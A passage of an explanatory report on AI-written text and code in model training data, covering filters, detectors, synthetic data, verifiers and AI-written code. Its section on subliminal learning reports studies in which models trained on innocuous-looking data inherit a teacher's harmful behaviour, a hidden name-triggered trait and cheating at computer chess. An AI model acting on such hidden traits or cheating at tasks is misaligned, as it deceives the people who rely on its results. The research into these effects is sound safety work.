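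The pipeline keeps the page with the latest crawl date from each group of near-copies. If a site owner has used a model to lightly edit an old page, the pipeline keeps the AI-edited version and discards the original.

The next step removed passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred in the corpus, such as headers and footers. Ettinger and colleagues then sorted the pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 levels of quality. They discarded the lowest-quality 40% of each topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. To choose the balance of topics, they trained many small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best one. The chosen mixture contained much more science and software than the raw web does.

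None of these steps checks whether a model wrote the page. The last stage removes AI-written pages with low quality scores and can put seven copies of a high-scoring one into the corpus.

### What quality classifiers reward

The score comes from a quality classifier. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) explain the standard method in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*:

1. A developer chooses a small set of good documents and a random sample of the crawl.
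2. A program turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. A simple classifier learns to tell the two sets apart.
4. The developer scores every page in the crawl and keeps the top fraction.

With equal numbers of examples from both sets, a perfect classifier would give a page this score:

score = frequency in the good set ÷ (frequency in the good set + frequency in the crawl)

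"Frequency" here means how common pages of that kind are. A page scores well if its kind is much more common in the good set than in the crawl, even if that kind is rare in both.

A quality filter can favor AI text because of the examples used to train it. Ettinger and colleagues took their good examples from four collections. OpenHermes and UltraChat consist mostly of model-written answers, and WildChat records people's conversations with ChatGPT. Only the fourth, a set of answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, is human writing. The bad examples came from web crawls made before 2023, which contain very little AI text.

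Suppose chatbot-style text makes up half of the good examples and 1% of the bad ones. A classifier that judged by style alone would give a page in that style a score of 0.50 ÷ 0.51, or 0.98. If a quarter of the bad examples were in that style, as they might be in a current crawl, the score would be 0.50 ÷ 0.75, or 0.67. Taking the bad examples from old crawls therefore raises the score of chatbot-style pages. A real classifier also responds to subject matter and vocabulary, so the effect is probably smaller than in this example.

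Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues at IBM (2025) applied several filters to an existing corpus, FineWeb, to produce *GneissWeb*, a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens. One filter was a classifier trained on 200,000 examples of good documents. The model Mixtral wrote 190,000 of them, and a larger version of Mixtral picked the other 10,000 by rating web pages for educational value. Models trained on GneissWeb scored 2.73 percentage points higher on 11 benchmarks than models trained on FineWeb.

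In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether a web page's writing style can raise its score. They told a model to rewrite 100,000 pages in the style of an encyclopedia without changing the information. Three widely used classifiers then scored both versions from 0 to 5. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6, and on one of the classifiers it rose in all 26 subject areas tested. With a cut-off of 3, the classifiers admitted 5% to 7% of rewritten pages whose originals had scored 2 or lower.

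Some of these higher scores may be deserved. Kang and colleagues found that AI-rephrased web pages sped up training when mixed with ordinary ones, so a tidier version of a page may be more useful. The experiment also can't separate the effect of encyclopedic style on the scores from that of AI style, because a model did all the rewriting.

Part of the bias seems to come from the model whose ratings trained the classifiers. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 pages by the same criteria, and the students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. These were the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages.

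Quality classifiers still improve models. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text filtered with varying strictness. Stricter filtering generally raised their scores on school science questions, but it often made them worse at predicting the good documents, in some cases worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. This suggests that the filter doesn't work by finding pages like the good documents, since that should have made the models better at predicting them.

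Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the filter helps mainly by removing noise. It favors pages that differ from the bulk of the crawl, whether or not they closely resemble the good set. This makes it useful against gibberish but less useful against fluent AI articles, which don't look like noise. *Gaperon* (2025) found that classifiers tend to rank text resembling test questions highly, so the filter can also let in unwanted pages.

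### Decoy text

Some website owners serve machine-generated decoy text to unwanted crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* measured how much of this text gets past reconstructions of the filtering pipelines used to build the FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline training datasets.

| Text | Passes FineWeb's filters | Passes DCLM's filters |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent decoy text | 0% to 6.7% | 0% to 2.0% |
| Fluent decoy text, often with errors | 13.0% | 0.1% |
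| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Assuming only English pages can pass FineWeb's filters, the filters stopped fluent decoys more often than real English pages, about 31% of which passed. Fluent decoys passed more often than ordinary pages overall, but under the same assumption that is because only 28% of the ordinary pages were in English.

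However, most of the filters' rejections came from a single rule about form, which rejected real technical documentation even more often than the fluent decoys. The filters did not reject any decoys for being wrong, though human checkers found errors in about 70% of a sample of the fluent ones. DCLM's quality classifier, used alone, rated 43% of the fluent decoys good enough to keep, compared with 11% of real English pages. Ordinary low-value AI output is probably wrong less often than text written to mislead, but these filters would miss its errors too, because they do not check accuracy.

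Stricter rules would also remove more good text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that a standard set of rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each field from the technical web pages the developers had selected. That is about 1.8 trillion tokens in total, or 13% of all the unique text in the final mixture. The team therefore separates technical pages from the rest before applying such rules. Developers with a lot of computing power have another reason to filter less, because Mohri and colleagues found that large models can get more out of unfiltered text than out of a small filtered corpus.

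### Detecting AI text before training

A developer could instead run a detector on every page and drop the pages it flags. This would be affordable with an open detector such as Open Pangram, which Visokay and colleagues used and which has about 3 billion parameters. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and training one takes about six. Checking all 8 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's cleaned web pages would therefore take about 5% of the computation used to pretrain the largest Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters. Commercial detectors can cost far more.

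Errors are the bigger problem. Suppose a quarter of 1,000 English pages contain AI text, and the detector performs as Open Pangram did in tests, catching 72% of AI text and wrongly flagging 4.5% of human pages. It would remove 180 of the 250 AI pages and 34 of the 750 human ones, cutting the AI share from 25% to about 9%. But on pages that combine English with another language, it would remove more than a quarter of the human pages.

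Detectors often miss text from the newest models, so a filter could remove the clumsy output of old models and leave the polished errors of new ones. It would also discard useful pages, such as an accurate article that a model helped to translate. Researchers know less about how detectors handle AI text that a person has edited, according to *RAG Collapse* (2026), a study of chatbots that draw on articles they wrote themselves.

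*SynthSentry* avoids judging single pages and scores a whole batch of documents. It uses three measures:

- how varied the vocabulary is
- how quickly the frequency of word sequences falls off from common to rare ones
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable a text is, since they tend to agree more on AI text

The program compares the batch with a sample of text from before AI writing became common. If the three measures varied independently of one another, the score would be:

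score = √(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²)

Each *z* is how many standard deviations one measure is from its average in the old sample. A batch that differs by 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations on three measures scores 3. The full formula also adjusts for correlations, so that two measures of nearly the same thing don't count twice. To set the threshold, a developer chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms on clean text, such as 5%. The developer then drops the highest-scoring batches until the rest of the corpus falls below the threshold.

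The method needs no labeled examples of AI text, and it ranked corpora by their degree of contamination almost as well when the text came from an unfamiliar family of models. But the tests covered only small English corpora. Legal, medical and programming texts are naturally repetitive, so each needs its own threshold. An early way of setting thresholds raised four times as many false alarms as intended. If a developer removes a larger share of the corpus than models wrote, the excess is human text.

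Developers can also select text for variety, regardless of who wrote it. *No Model Required* (2026) tests a filter that measures how soon a text repeats sequences of words. The filter doesn't need a language model, so it takes almost no compute to run. After six rounds of fine-tuning on generated text, models trained with the filter produced 42% more distinct three-word sequences and had a 30% larger vocabulary than models trained without it. The filter doesn't check facts, so a varied but false page would still pass.

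### Date cut-offs

The most reliable way to exclude AI text is to use old crawls. An archive's capture date proves that the text existed by that day, so a page captured in 2021 can't contain anything ChatGPT wrote. The publication date printed on a page is much weaker evidence, because the owner can change the date or the text.

A model trained only on text from before a cutoff date lacks knowledge of everything since. Developers can reduce this loss by setting a different date for each source. Ettinger and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, a small set of scientific papers up to April 2023, and web pages and a much larger set of academic documents up to December 2024. Their reasons had little to do with AI text, but the dates still affect how much of it they collected. Visokay and colleagues' estimated growth rates imply that about 11% of pages contained AI text at the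 beginning of 2025. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model whose web data runs to October 2025, when the figure was about 17%.

A developer could also use dates to label pages instead of excluding them, for example by giving more weight to text from before 2022. A page that has stayed almost the same since 2015 has many captures, and the earliest one proves that no chatbot wrote it. Olmo 3's deduplication discards that evidence because it keeps only the latest near-copy. Developers could preserve it with little extra work by recording the earliest capture date before deleting the other copies.

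### Lists of trusted sources

Developers can also favor sites with a good reputation, but a strict version of this would discard most pages. In the data from Visokay and colleagues, a list limited to the few hundred domains in the top PageRank tier would keep only 2.7% of pages, and 11.6% of those would still contain AI text. The top tier's advantage over the lower tiers persists when they compare pages of similar language, length and type of domain.

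Even the top tier may contain so much AI text partly because it includes platforms such as WordPress.org and Wix, which host other people's writing. A trusted site can therefore contain untrustworthy pages. Lists of trusted sites also go out of date when owners sell their sites or start using AI.

The excluded sites contain a large part of the tail. The two lowest tiers hold 70.5% of pages and include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, an Argentine financial planner and a city council in the canton of Zurich. Much of what such sites publish about their owners' affairs appears nowhere else. A developer who drops them to prevent model collapse would immediately lose the rare material that collapse could remove over several generations.

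### Provenance records and watermarks

A provenance record is a label that stays with a document and states its origin, including whether a model wrote it. Such labels already work when one developer uses another's dataset. For example, the Nemotron-CC corpus separates AI-rephrased pages from ordinary web pages, and *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports using only the non-synthetic part, about 4.3 trillion tokens.

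Nemotron-CC's "synthetic" label covers only text generated for the dataset itself. AI articles that a crawler had already picked up went into the non-synthetic part. Records are harder to keep on the open web, because the label is lost when somebody copies the words into a new page. A missing label also doesn't show that a person wrote the page, as long as most human-written pages have no label.

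A watermark is a signal hidden in the wording, so it can survive copying. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at every step, and the model slightly favors one half. Anyone with the key can count the favored tokens. In 200 tokens of human text, about 100 would be favored by chance, give or take 7. A count of 140 would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million such texts.

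Watermarking takes little extra computation, but it depends on the company behind a model to add the watermark and let other developers check for it. People who run an open model on their own computers can switch the watermark off, and rewriting a text with a second model can erase it. Watermarks could help a developer recognize its own model's output in a new web crawl, but the lack of a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the page.

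### What developers say they remove

The clearest case of outright removal involves images. According to the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese company MOSI removed duplicates from the data for its image generator, then used its own detector to remove AI-generated images. Together, these steps cut the collection from about 5 billion images to 3 billion.

The report doesn't separate the two steps, and duplicates may account for most of the cut. One large source, ReLAION, also lost 39% of its images, though it is a cleaned version of a collection published in early 2022, when AI images were still rare. A small collection of paintings lost only 6%.

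The same team decided against most other filtering. In an early experiment, it also filtered the ReLAION images by size, brightness, watermarks and similar features, keeping 43% of them. The model trained on these was worse on three of four tests and nearly the same on the fourth. Its score for drawing legible text fell from 0.52 to 0.12. The team now keeps images with flaws such as watermarks and describes the flaws in the captions, so that the model learns to recognize them. The experiment didn't test whether removing AI images helped.

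The Chinese company DeepSeek discloses something similar for text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports filtering out batch-generated and templated web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports removing model-generated text with "limited information gain", including the output of weaker models and poor machine translations. This rule allows AI text that adds something, which is probably a better aim than removing all text that a model helped produce, but it is harder to apply because someone has to decide what a page adds.

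Such statements are unusual. *Dream machine* (2026), a work on AI and the creative industries, criticizes companies for mostly not disclosing how far they filter AI content out of their training data. It describes the AI-generated share of the training data for several open models, including Qwen and the image generator FLUX, as "substantial" to "unknown".

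## Why do developers train on AI output on purpose?

DeepSeek removes mass-produced web pages from its training data, but many developers deliberately train on large amounts of text written by models. The data company Datology AI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text and code for the open model Trinity Large, which has a training mixture of 20 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). In *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, the Chinese company JD.com reports that more than 60% of the data was synthetic during mid-training, a late part of pretraining that concentrates on the best material.

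Developers train on AI output partly because good text is scarce. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) cites concerns that high-quality pretraining text is running out. The South Korean company NAVER explains in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) that it generates text to make up for a shortage of good Korean documents.

Text that a model writes without a source or a check contains no information beyond what the model learned in training. Developers therefore add outside information, which can come from a source page, a stronger model or a verifier.

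### Rephrasing web pages

Rephrasing keeps a page's content and changes its form:

1. The developer picks pages from a web crawl.
2. A model rewrites each page according to an instruction, for example as a list of questions and answers.
3. Simple filters remove broken output.
4. The developer mixes the rewritten pages with ordinary ones and trains a new model on both.

The information in an AI-rewritten page comes from the source page. A model might turn a rambling forum thread about a leaking boiler into five questions with direct answers, so that the new model spends less of its training predicting greetings and jokes.

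Kang and colleagues measured how much this helps. They had the model Mistral 7B rewrite Common Crawl pages either as clear, encyclopedia-like prose or as conversational questions and answers. When there was plenty of data, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same test loss five to ten times as fast as models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training only on ordinary ones.

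They also searched for the best share of each kind of AI text:

- **Encyclopedia-style pages** worked best at about 30% in runs of every size.
- **Questions and answers** worked best at about 50% in small runs, falling toward 30% in larger ones.
- **Textbook-style chapters** often worked best below 5% in small runs, and at higher shares in larger ones.

The 30% figure is approximate because they tested no shares between 20% and 50% in this search. Their fitted curves suggest that larger models benefit less from synthetic text. They found the speed-up with unfiltered pages, so a developer that already filters its pages would probably see a smaller one.

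Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a tougher comparison. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on twelve benchmarks. The best existing web corpus they tested, DCLM, gave an average of 13.8. Most of the older rephrasing instructions, including one that asked for Wikipedia-style prose, did no better than that. Four more structured formats did better, at least when high-quality web pages made up half of the mixture:

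| Format of the rewritten pages | Rewritten pages only | Half rewritten, half web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables with a question | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Lists of questions and answers | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

In a further test, every mix with 10% to 90% synthetic data beat DCLM, and mixes with 60% to 80% did best, at least twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. The difference may come from what the two teams measured. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict existing text, most of it written by people. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, which consist largely of questions, and their rewritten pages also contain many questions.

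Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training data with data that merely resembles the tests. Training on pages rewritten as tables raised the score on SQuAD v2, a reading test, by 18.7 points, which alone raises the average across twelve tests by about 1.6 points. But the same models did worse than the DCLM model on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense.

The size of the rewriting model hardly mattered once it had about a billion parameters. Word problems from the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 gave a score of 15.3, and those from the 27-billion-parameter version gave 14.8. If the benefit came from the rewriting model's own knowledge, the larger version's problems should have given a higher score. Datology AI, which sells this kind of data work, also reports that simple summaries nearly matched a much more expensive method.

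Rewriting can also make low-quality pages useful for training. Models trained only on FineWeb's high-quality pages scored 11.8. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of those pages with rewritten low-quality ones, the score rose to 13.0. Rewriting with a small model also reduces the computing needed. The team produced an open dataset of 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of computing on H100 chips.

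The main drawback they found was monotony. They compared word problems written by two small models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. In a sample of 1,000 from each, all of Qwen 3's outputs had a clear problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Yet SmolLM2's text made better training data. In a sample of 10,000, 7,619 of Qwen 3's outputs began with "Problem:", while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings.

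Niklaus and colleagues call this "template collapse" and conclude that variety matters more than following the format. The correlation between uniform formatting and lower scores was weak (−0.29), so uniformity is probably only part of the explanation. SmolLM2's own training had also included rewriting tasks.

### Textbook passages and stronger models

A developer can also give a model only a topic and have it write the text. Kang and colleagues made their textbook-style chapters this way, using keywords from Common Crawl pages as topics. The facts in these chapters come from what the generator learned in training. A chapter may explain something more clearly than the web does, but it can't contain facts the generator never learned, and it may contain mistakes. This helps explain why such chapters did badly as the only training data.

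Training on AI output makes more sense when the model generating it knows more than the new model would otherwise learn. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the South Korean company SK Telecom produces such data for its model A.X K1. The company collects questions from real users and technical keywords from science textbooks, has teacher models write full explanations, and filters the results with classifiers. The stated aim is to draw out knowledge stored in the teachers that may be rare in the training text.

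This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. The two main methods are to train the student on text the teacher generated and to train it on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word. After "so long and thanks for", generated text gives the student only one next word, such as "all", while the probabilities also show how likely the teacher rated "the", "your" and "that". Training on probabilities passes on far more information per word, including information about rare words, but it requires access to the teacher's probabilities.

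Distillation gives the student model information that the teacher model has and the student lacks. The teacher would gain very little from training on the same answers. The student can also pick up the teacher's errors, so distillation works best when the teacher's answers are checked.

### Keeping only what passes a check

Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions and 60% of them are right. A verifier that passes 95% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones keeps 570 of the 600 right solutions and 40 of the 400 wrong ones. About 93% of those 610 solutions are right, up from 60%, because the verifier added information about which of the model's solutions to trust.

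The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds of being right after the check = odds before × (pass rate for right answers ÷ pass rate for wrong answers)

Here the odds that an answer is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, before the check. Passing the check multiplies them by 95 ÷ 10, or 9.5, which gives 14.25 to 1. A verifier that passed right and wrong answers equally often would leave the odds unchanged.

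The same verifier is much less useful on hard problems. If the model gets only 5% of 1,000 attempts right, about 48 right solutions and 95 wrong ones pass, so two-thirds of the remaining data are wrong. Filtering also skews the data toward easy problems. If the model gets 90% of 1,000 attempts at easy problems right, 855 right solutions pass, compared with 48 from the hard problems.

JD.com applies such a check to solutions that a DeepSeek model wrote for science and engineering problems. It keeps a solution only if it matches a known answer or agrees with the majority of the model's attempts. A known answer brings in outside information, but a vote only compares the model's attempts with each other. Voting therefore filters out occasional errors, but it reinforces an error that the model makes most of the time. For example, if the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same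 wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote of five attempts will be right only 32% of the time.

NAVER starts from problems with known answers and has a model fill in the reasoning between them. The known answer constrains the reasoning, although faulty steps can still lead to a right answer. Developers can test program code by running it.

### Can a verifier prevent collapse?

*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that developers can keep scaling up with synthetic data as long as they verify it. Most of the mathematical results that predict collapse, including the permanent error in *Strong Model Collapse*, assume that nobody selects the generated examples.

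Real verifiers make mistakes, however. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when an imperfect verifier filters the data in every generation, again using linear regression. The verifier compares each example with its own estimate of the true relationship, which may be somewhat wrong. Its only output is whether the example is close enough to accept.

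A simpler case with a single number shows what follows:

1. The true average of some quantity is 10. The verifier believes it is 10.5 and accepts only numbers within 1 of that.
2. A model trained on a few real examples puts the average at 9, and generates numbers scattered around 9.
3. The verifier rejects most of the low ones, so the accepted numbers average more than 9.
4. The next model learns from the accepted numbers and makes a higher estimate. The process repeats.

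With large samples, the estimate rises past 10 and settles at 10.5, so the error falls from 1 to 0 and then grows to 0.5. Yi and colleagues prove that the same happens in regression. Filtering can improve a model at first, but in the long run the model's estimate converges to the verifier's. A stricter verifier only changes how fast this happens. The final model can still be better than the first if the verifier's error is smaller than the first model's, as it is here.

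They found a similar benefit in an image generator that had learned from only 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on its own verified output, it drew digits that looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real pictures. Without the verifier, its digits became much worse. The improvement must have come through the verifier, because the generator saw no new real pictures.

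A verifier can also make the training data less varied. Yi and colleagues cite a result by Ferbach and colleagues (2024) that a model trained on data chosen by a reward score ends up producing only the highest-scoring outputs. Even a verifier that checks correctness can reduce variety if the 5% of correct solutions it wrongly rejects are mostly unusual ones.

### Hidden traits in clean data

A student can also acquire a teacher's traits from data that seem to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

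1. Researchers instruct a model to love a certain animal, such as owls.
2. This teacher continues sequences of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. A filter removes any output that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. A second copy of the original model, without the instruction, trains on the remaining numbers.
5. Researchers ask the second copy about its favorite animal.

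*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that, in the original study, students of a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than usual. A teacher trained to behave harmfully also passed on that behavior through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

Gisler and colleagues showed that paraphrases can carry such traits too. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as software updates and microscopes. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a word filter removed references to dolphins. Another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on these paraphrases, then chose dolphins 19 points more often than a copy trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases.

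The effect was 18 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. It was 11 points for eagles and 2 to 3 points for wolves and elephants, with no clear effect for owls.

More serious traits can pass through in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess. Its student, also trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. In all their experiments, the trait was weaker in the student than in the teacher.

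### Which models can pass traits on?

In the original study, the preference for owls passed from teacher to student only if both came from the same base model, meaning the same pretrained model before any further training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. When a student from the same base model learns to write those numbers, it acquires a similar shift and so also prefers owls. In a different model, the same numbers don't correspond to the same shift. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that the two models must begin training from the same initial parameters.

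Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the condition is not absolute. They tested many pairs of small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference. A run counted as a success if the student favored its teacher's preferred animal more than every control did.

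| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different initial parameters and training corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

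With number sequences, the effect can occur between models that don't share a base model, but it is usually much weaker. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, the effect was about as strong between different models as between identical ones. This is less surprising, because the probabilities can directly reveal the teacher's bias toward the word "bear". When Tang and colleagues hid the probabilities of animal names, the effect shrank sharply, and it almost vanished when the student was a larger Pythia model than the teacher.

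The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. It disappeared when they retrained the whole model, though Tang and colleagues observed it when they did so with a small Pythia model. It also depended on the instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. In one case, a student model gave wolves as its answer 50% of the time with the instructions used in its training, but only 13% of the time without any instructions, close to the original model's 9%.

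Content filters miss these traits because no single document needs to look suspicious. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers, preserving only how often the teacher used each number at the start of a sequence. In Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, so much of the signal lay in frequencies across thousands of examples. In OLMo models, only 5% to 36% remained. A verifier that checks answers would probably miss the signal too, since a correct solution can contain the teacher's habits of wording.

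The risk is probably low when a developer pretrains a new model from scratch on pages that an unrelated model rephrased. It is higher when a company uses one version of its model to write fine-tuning data for another version of the same base model. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each piece of data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

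## Does AI-written code spoil the code that models learn from?

AI writes at least a fifth of the new code in active software projects, but there is little evidence so far that this code makes later models worse. The AI-written code that people accept into their projects is on average about as good as human code. Model developers can also test code before training on it and reject what fails, though tests miss many faults, including security flaws and needless repetition.

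### The AI share of new code

At the end of 2024, AI wrote about 30% of new functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) by US contributors to Python projects on GitHub, according to *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025). The paper puts the share at 24% in Germany and 12% in China. The version published in *Science* in 2026 gives 29% for the US.

These figures come from a classifier whose human examples were mostly functions from 2018, before capable models existed. To make matching AI examples, one model described each function in English and another wrote new code from the description. When given one AI function and one human function it had not seen before, the classifier would rate the AI function as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. It may do worse on code that a person has edited, because its AI examples were unedited model output.

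Estimates for 2026 rely instead on traces left by coding agents, models that edit files and run commands by themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for these traces in the pull requests (proposed changes) of 1,152 code repositories. Pull requests with traces contained 22.5% of all submitted lines in the second quarter of 2026 (95% interval 19.6% to 25.0%), up from 13.6% a quarter earlier. The method can't detect code that people pasted from a chatbot or accepted from an autocomplete tool, so the true share of AI-written code is probably higher.

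Counts also depend on which traces researchers look for. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched for commits, or saved changes, by Anthropic's agent Claude Code. They found 28,154 commits when they looked only for the agent's own account, and 850,157 when they also searched for its signature in commit messages.

### Is it worse than human code?

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, identified code that developers had labeled as AI-written, for example with the comment "generated by ChatGPT". They matched about 44,000 pieces with older human code of similar length from the same projects. The differences were tiny or absent on most of 77 measures. A program that scans for bugs and security problems raised 10.0 warnings per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.6 per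 1,000 lines of human code, with almost no difference in high-risk warnings. But AI code needed more follow-up changes over the next 90 days. Developers who label their AI code may check it more carefully than others do.

The evidence on duplication is mixed. In the same study, 14% of AI lines and 28% of human lines were duplicates. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found the opposite in pull requests, where agents' had an average redundancy score of 0.29 and people's had 0.15. The results may differ because of the samples. A developer who asks ChatGPT for one function can fit it into the project by hand, while an agent may write something the project already has.

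Studies also disagree on whether AI-written code is reworked sooner than human-written code. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 33,596 agent pull requests with 6,618 human ones. Functions and other named elements added by agents disappeared after a median of 3 days, compared with 34 days for those added by people. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, compared AI-written and human-written code within the same projects and found no significant difference in how soon lines changed. However, the AI-written code received defect fixes at 1.49 times the rate of the human-written code.

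Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such results depend on the method by following 854,139 lines of code in 215 repositories and analyzing them in 88 ways. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Code from Devin, which works more independently, was changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across repositories. Those analyses treated every line as independent evidence, though a single commit often changes many lines. After a correction for this, only 3 of the 22 showed a difference, no more than chance would produce. The higher rate of defect fixes in Xia and Miller's study also depended on how researchers identified fixes.

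These studies give little reason to think that accepted AI code is much worse to learn from than human code. They provide less evidence about the many personal projects that nobody reviews, which crawlers can also collect.

### Security flaws spread without training

Older security findings are partly out of date. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of AI-written samples failed, and newer models did no better than older ones. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent work showing that newer models write code with fewer flaws, though some remain.

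Their own experiment shows that the security of code written by a capable model depends heavily on the surrounding code. They took 20 places in real C and C++ projects that had once contained a known memory flaw, removed the code, and had agents write it again. In one version of each project, similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check, and in the other it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code had the check and 42% when it didn't. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average drop was 35 percentage points.

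When asked to review their faulty code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time, so they had often copied a problem they could recognize. Bad code can therefore spoil new code before anyone trains a model on it. Warning the agents about existing bugs reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

### From a repository to a reward

A computer can't run an essay to find out whether it is right, but it can run a program. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese model, describes how its developers turn public repositories into training tasks. Suppose a calendar program rejects February 29:

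1. The developers collect the issue, in which a user reported the bug, and the pull request that fixed it. Rules and a language model discard unsuitable pairs.
2. Software works out what the calendar program needs in order to run, installs it in an isolated environment, and finds the command that starts the project's tests.
3. The tests run on the code from before and after the fix. A test for February 29 fails before and passes after, so it can show whether a new solution works. Tests for other dates pass both times, so they can show whether a new solution breaks anything.
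4. The model being trained receives the issue and the old code, and tries to fix the bug itself.
5. The tests run on the model's version. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning makes successful behavior more likely.

The GLM-5 team built more than 10,000 environments this way, in nine programming languages. JD.com's similar pipeline, described in *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, accepts only repositories with more than 10 stars (user bookmarks) and at least two accepted pull requests. This excludes many throwaway projects, whether people or AI wrote them.

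Getting a project to run is often the hardest step. *DockSmith* (2026) presents a model trained to do this. It set a record for open models on one benchmark, but it produced tests that failed before the fix and passed after it in only 40% of cases. The pipeline in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) discards a pull request if its tests fail in the most similar environment already available. The resulting tasks probably overrepresent projects that are easy to install and well tested. Running all the code in a pretraining corpus to check it would be impractical, so this kind of check protects post-training much better than pretraining.

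### What tests miss

A test checks only what its author thought of. Suppose a model believes that every fourth year is a leap year. It writes calendar code and tests it on 2024 and 2028. The code passes, but it will be wrong for 2100. People who write tests add information that the model may lack, whereas a model that tests its own code can repeat its own misunderstanding. AI-written tests can also be wrong and reject good code. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, cite a study that recovered valuable training data by no longer requiring code to pass every such test.

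Ordinary tests also tend to use inputs the program expects, while attackers look for unexpected ones. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a flaw that GitHub Copilot introduced in hysteria2, a public repository, which could have let outsiders run their own commands. A later change, also made with Copilot's help, removed the flaw. Sun and colleagues could measure security only because they ran known attacks against the finished code.

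Maintainability is even harder to test. A program with the same calculation copied into five places can pass every test, but when the calculation changes, somebody has to find all five copies. Rewarding a model only for passing tests does not discourage this duplication.

### Training code models on their own output

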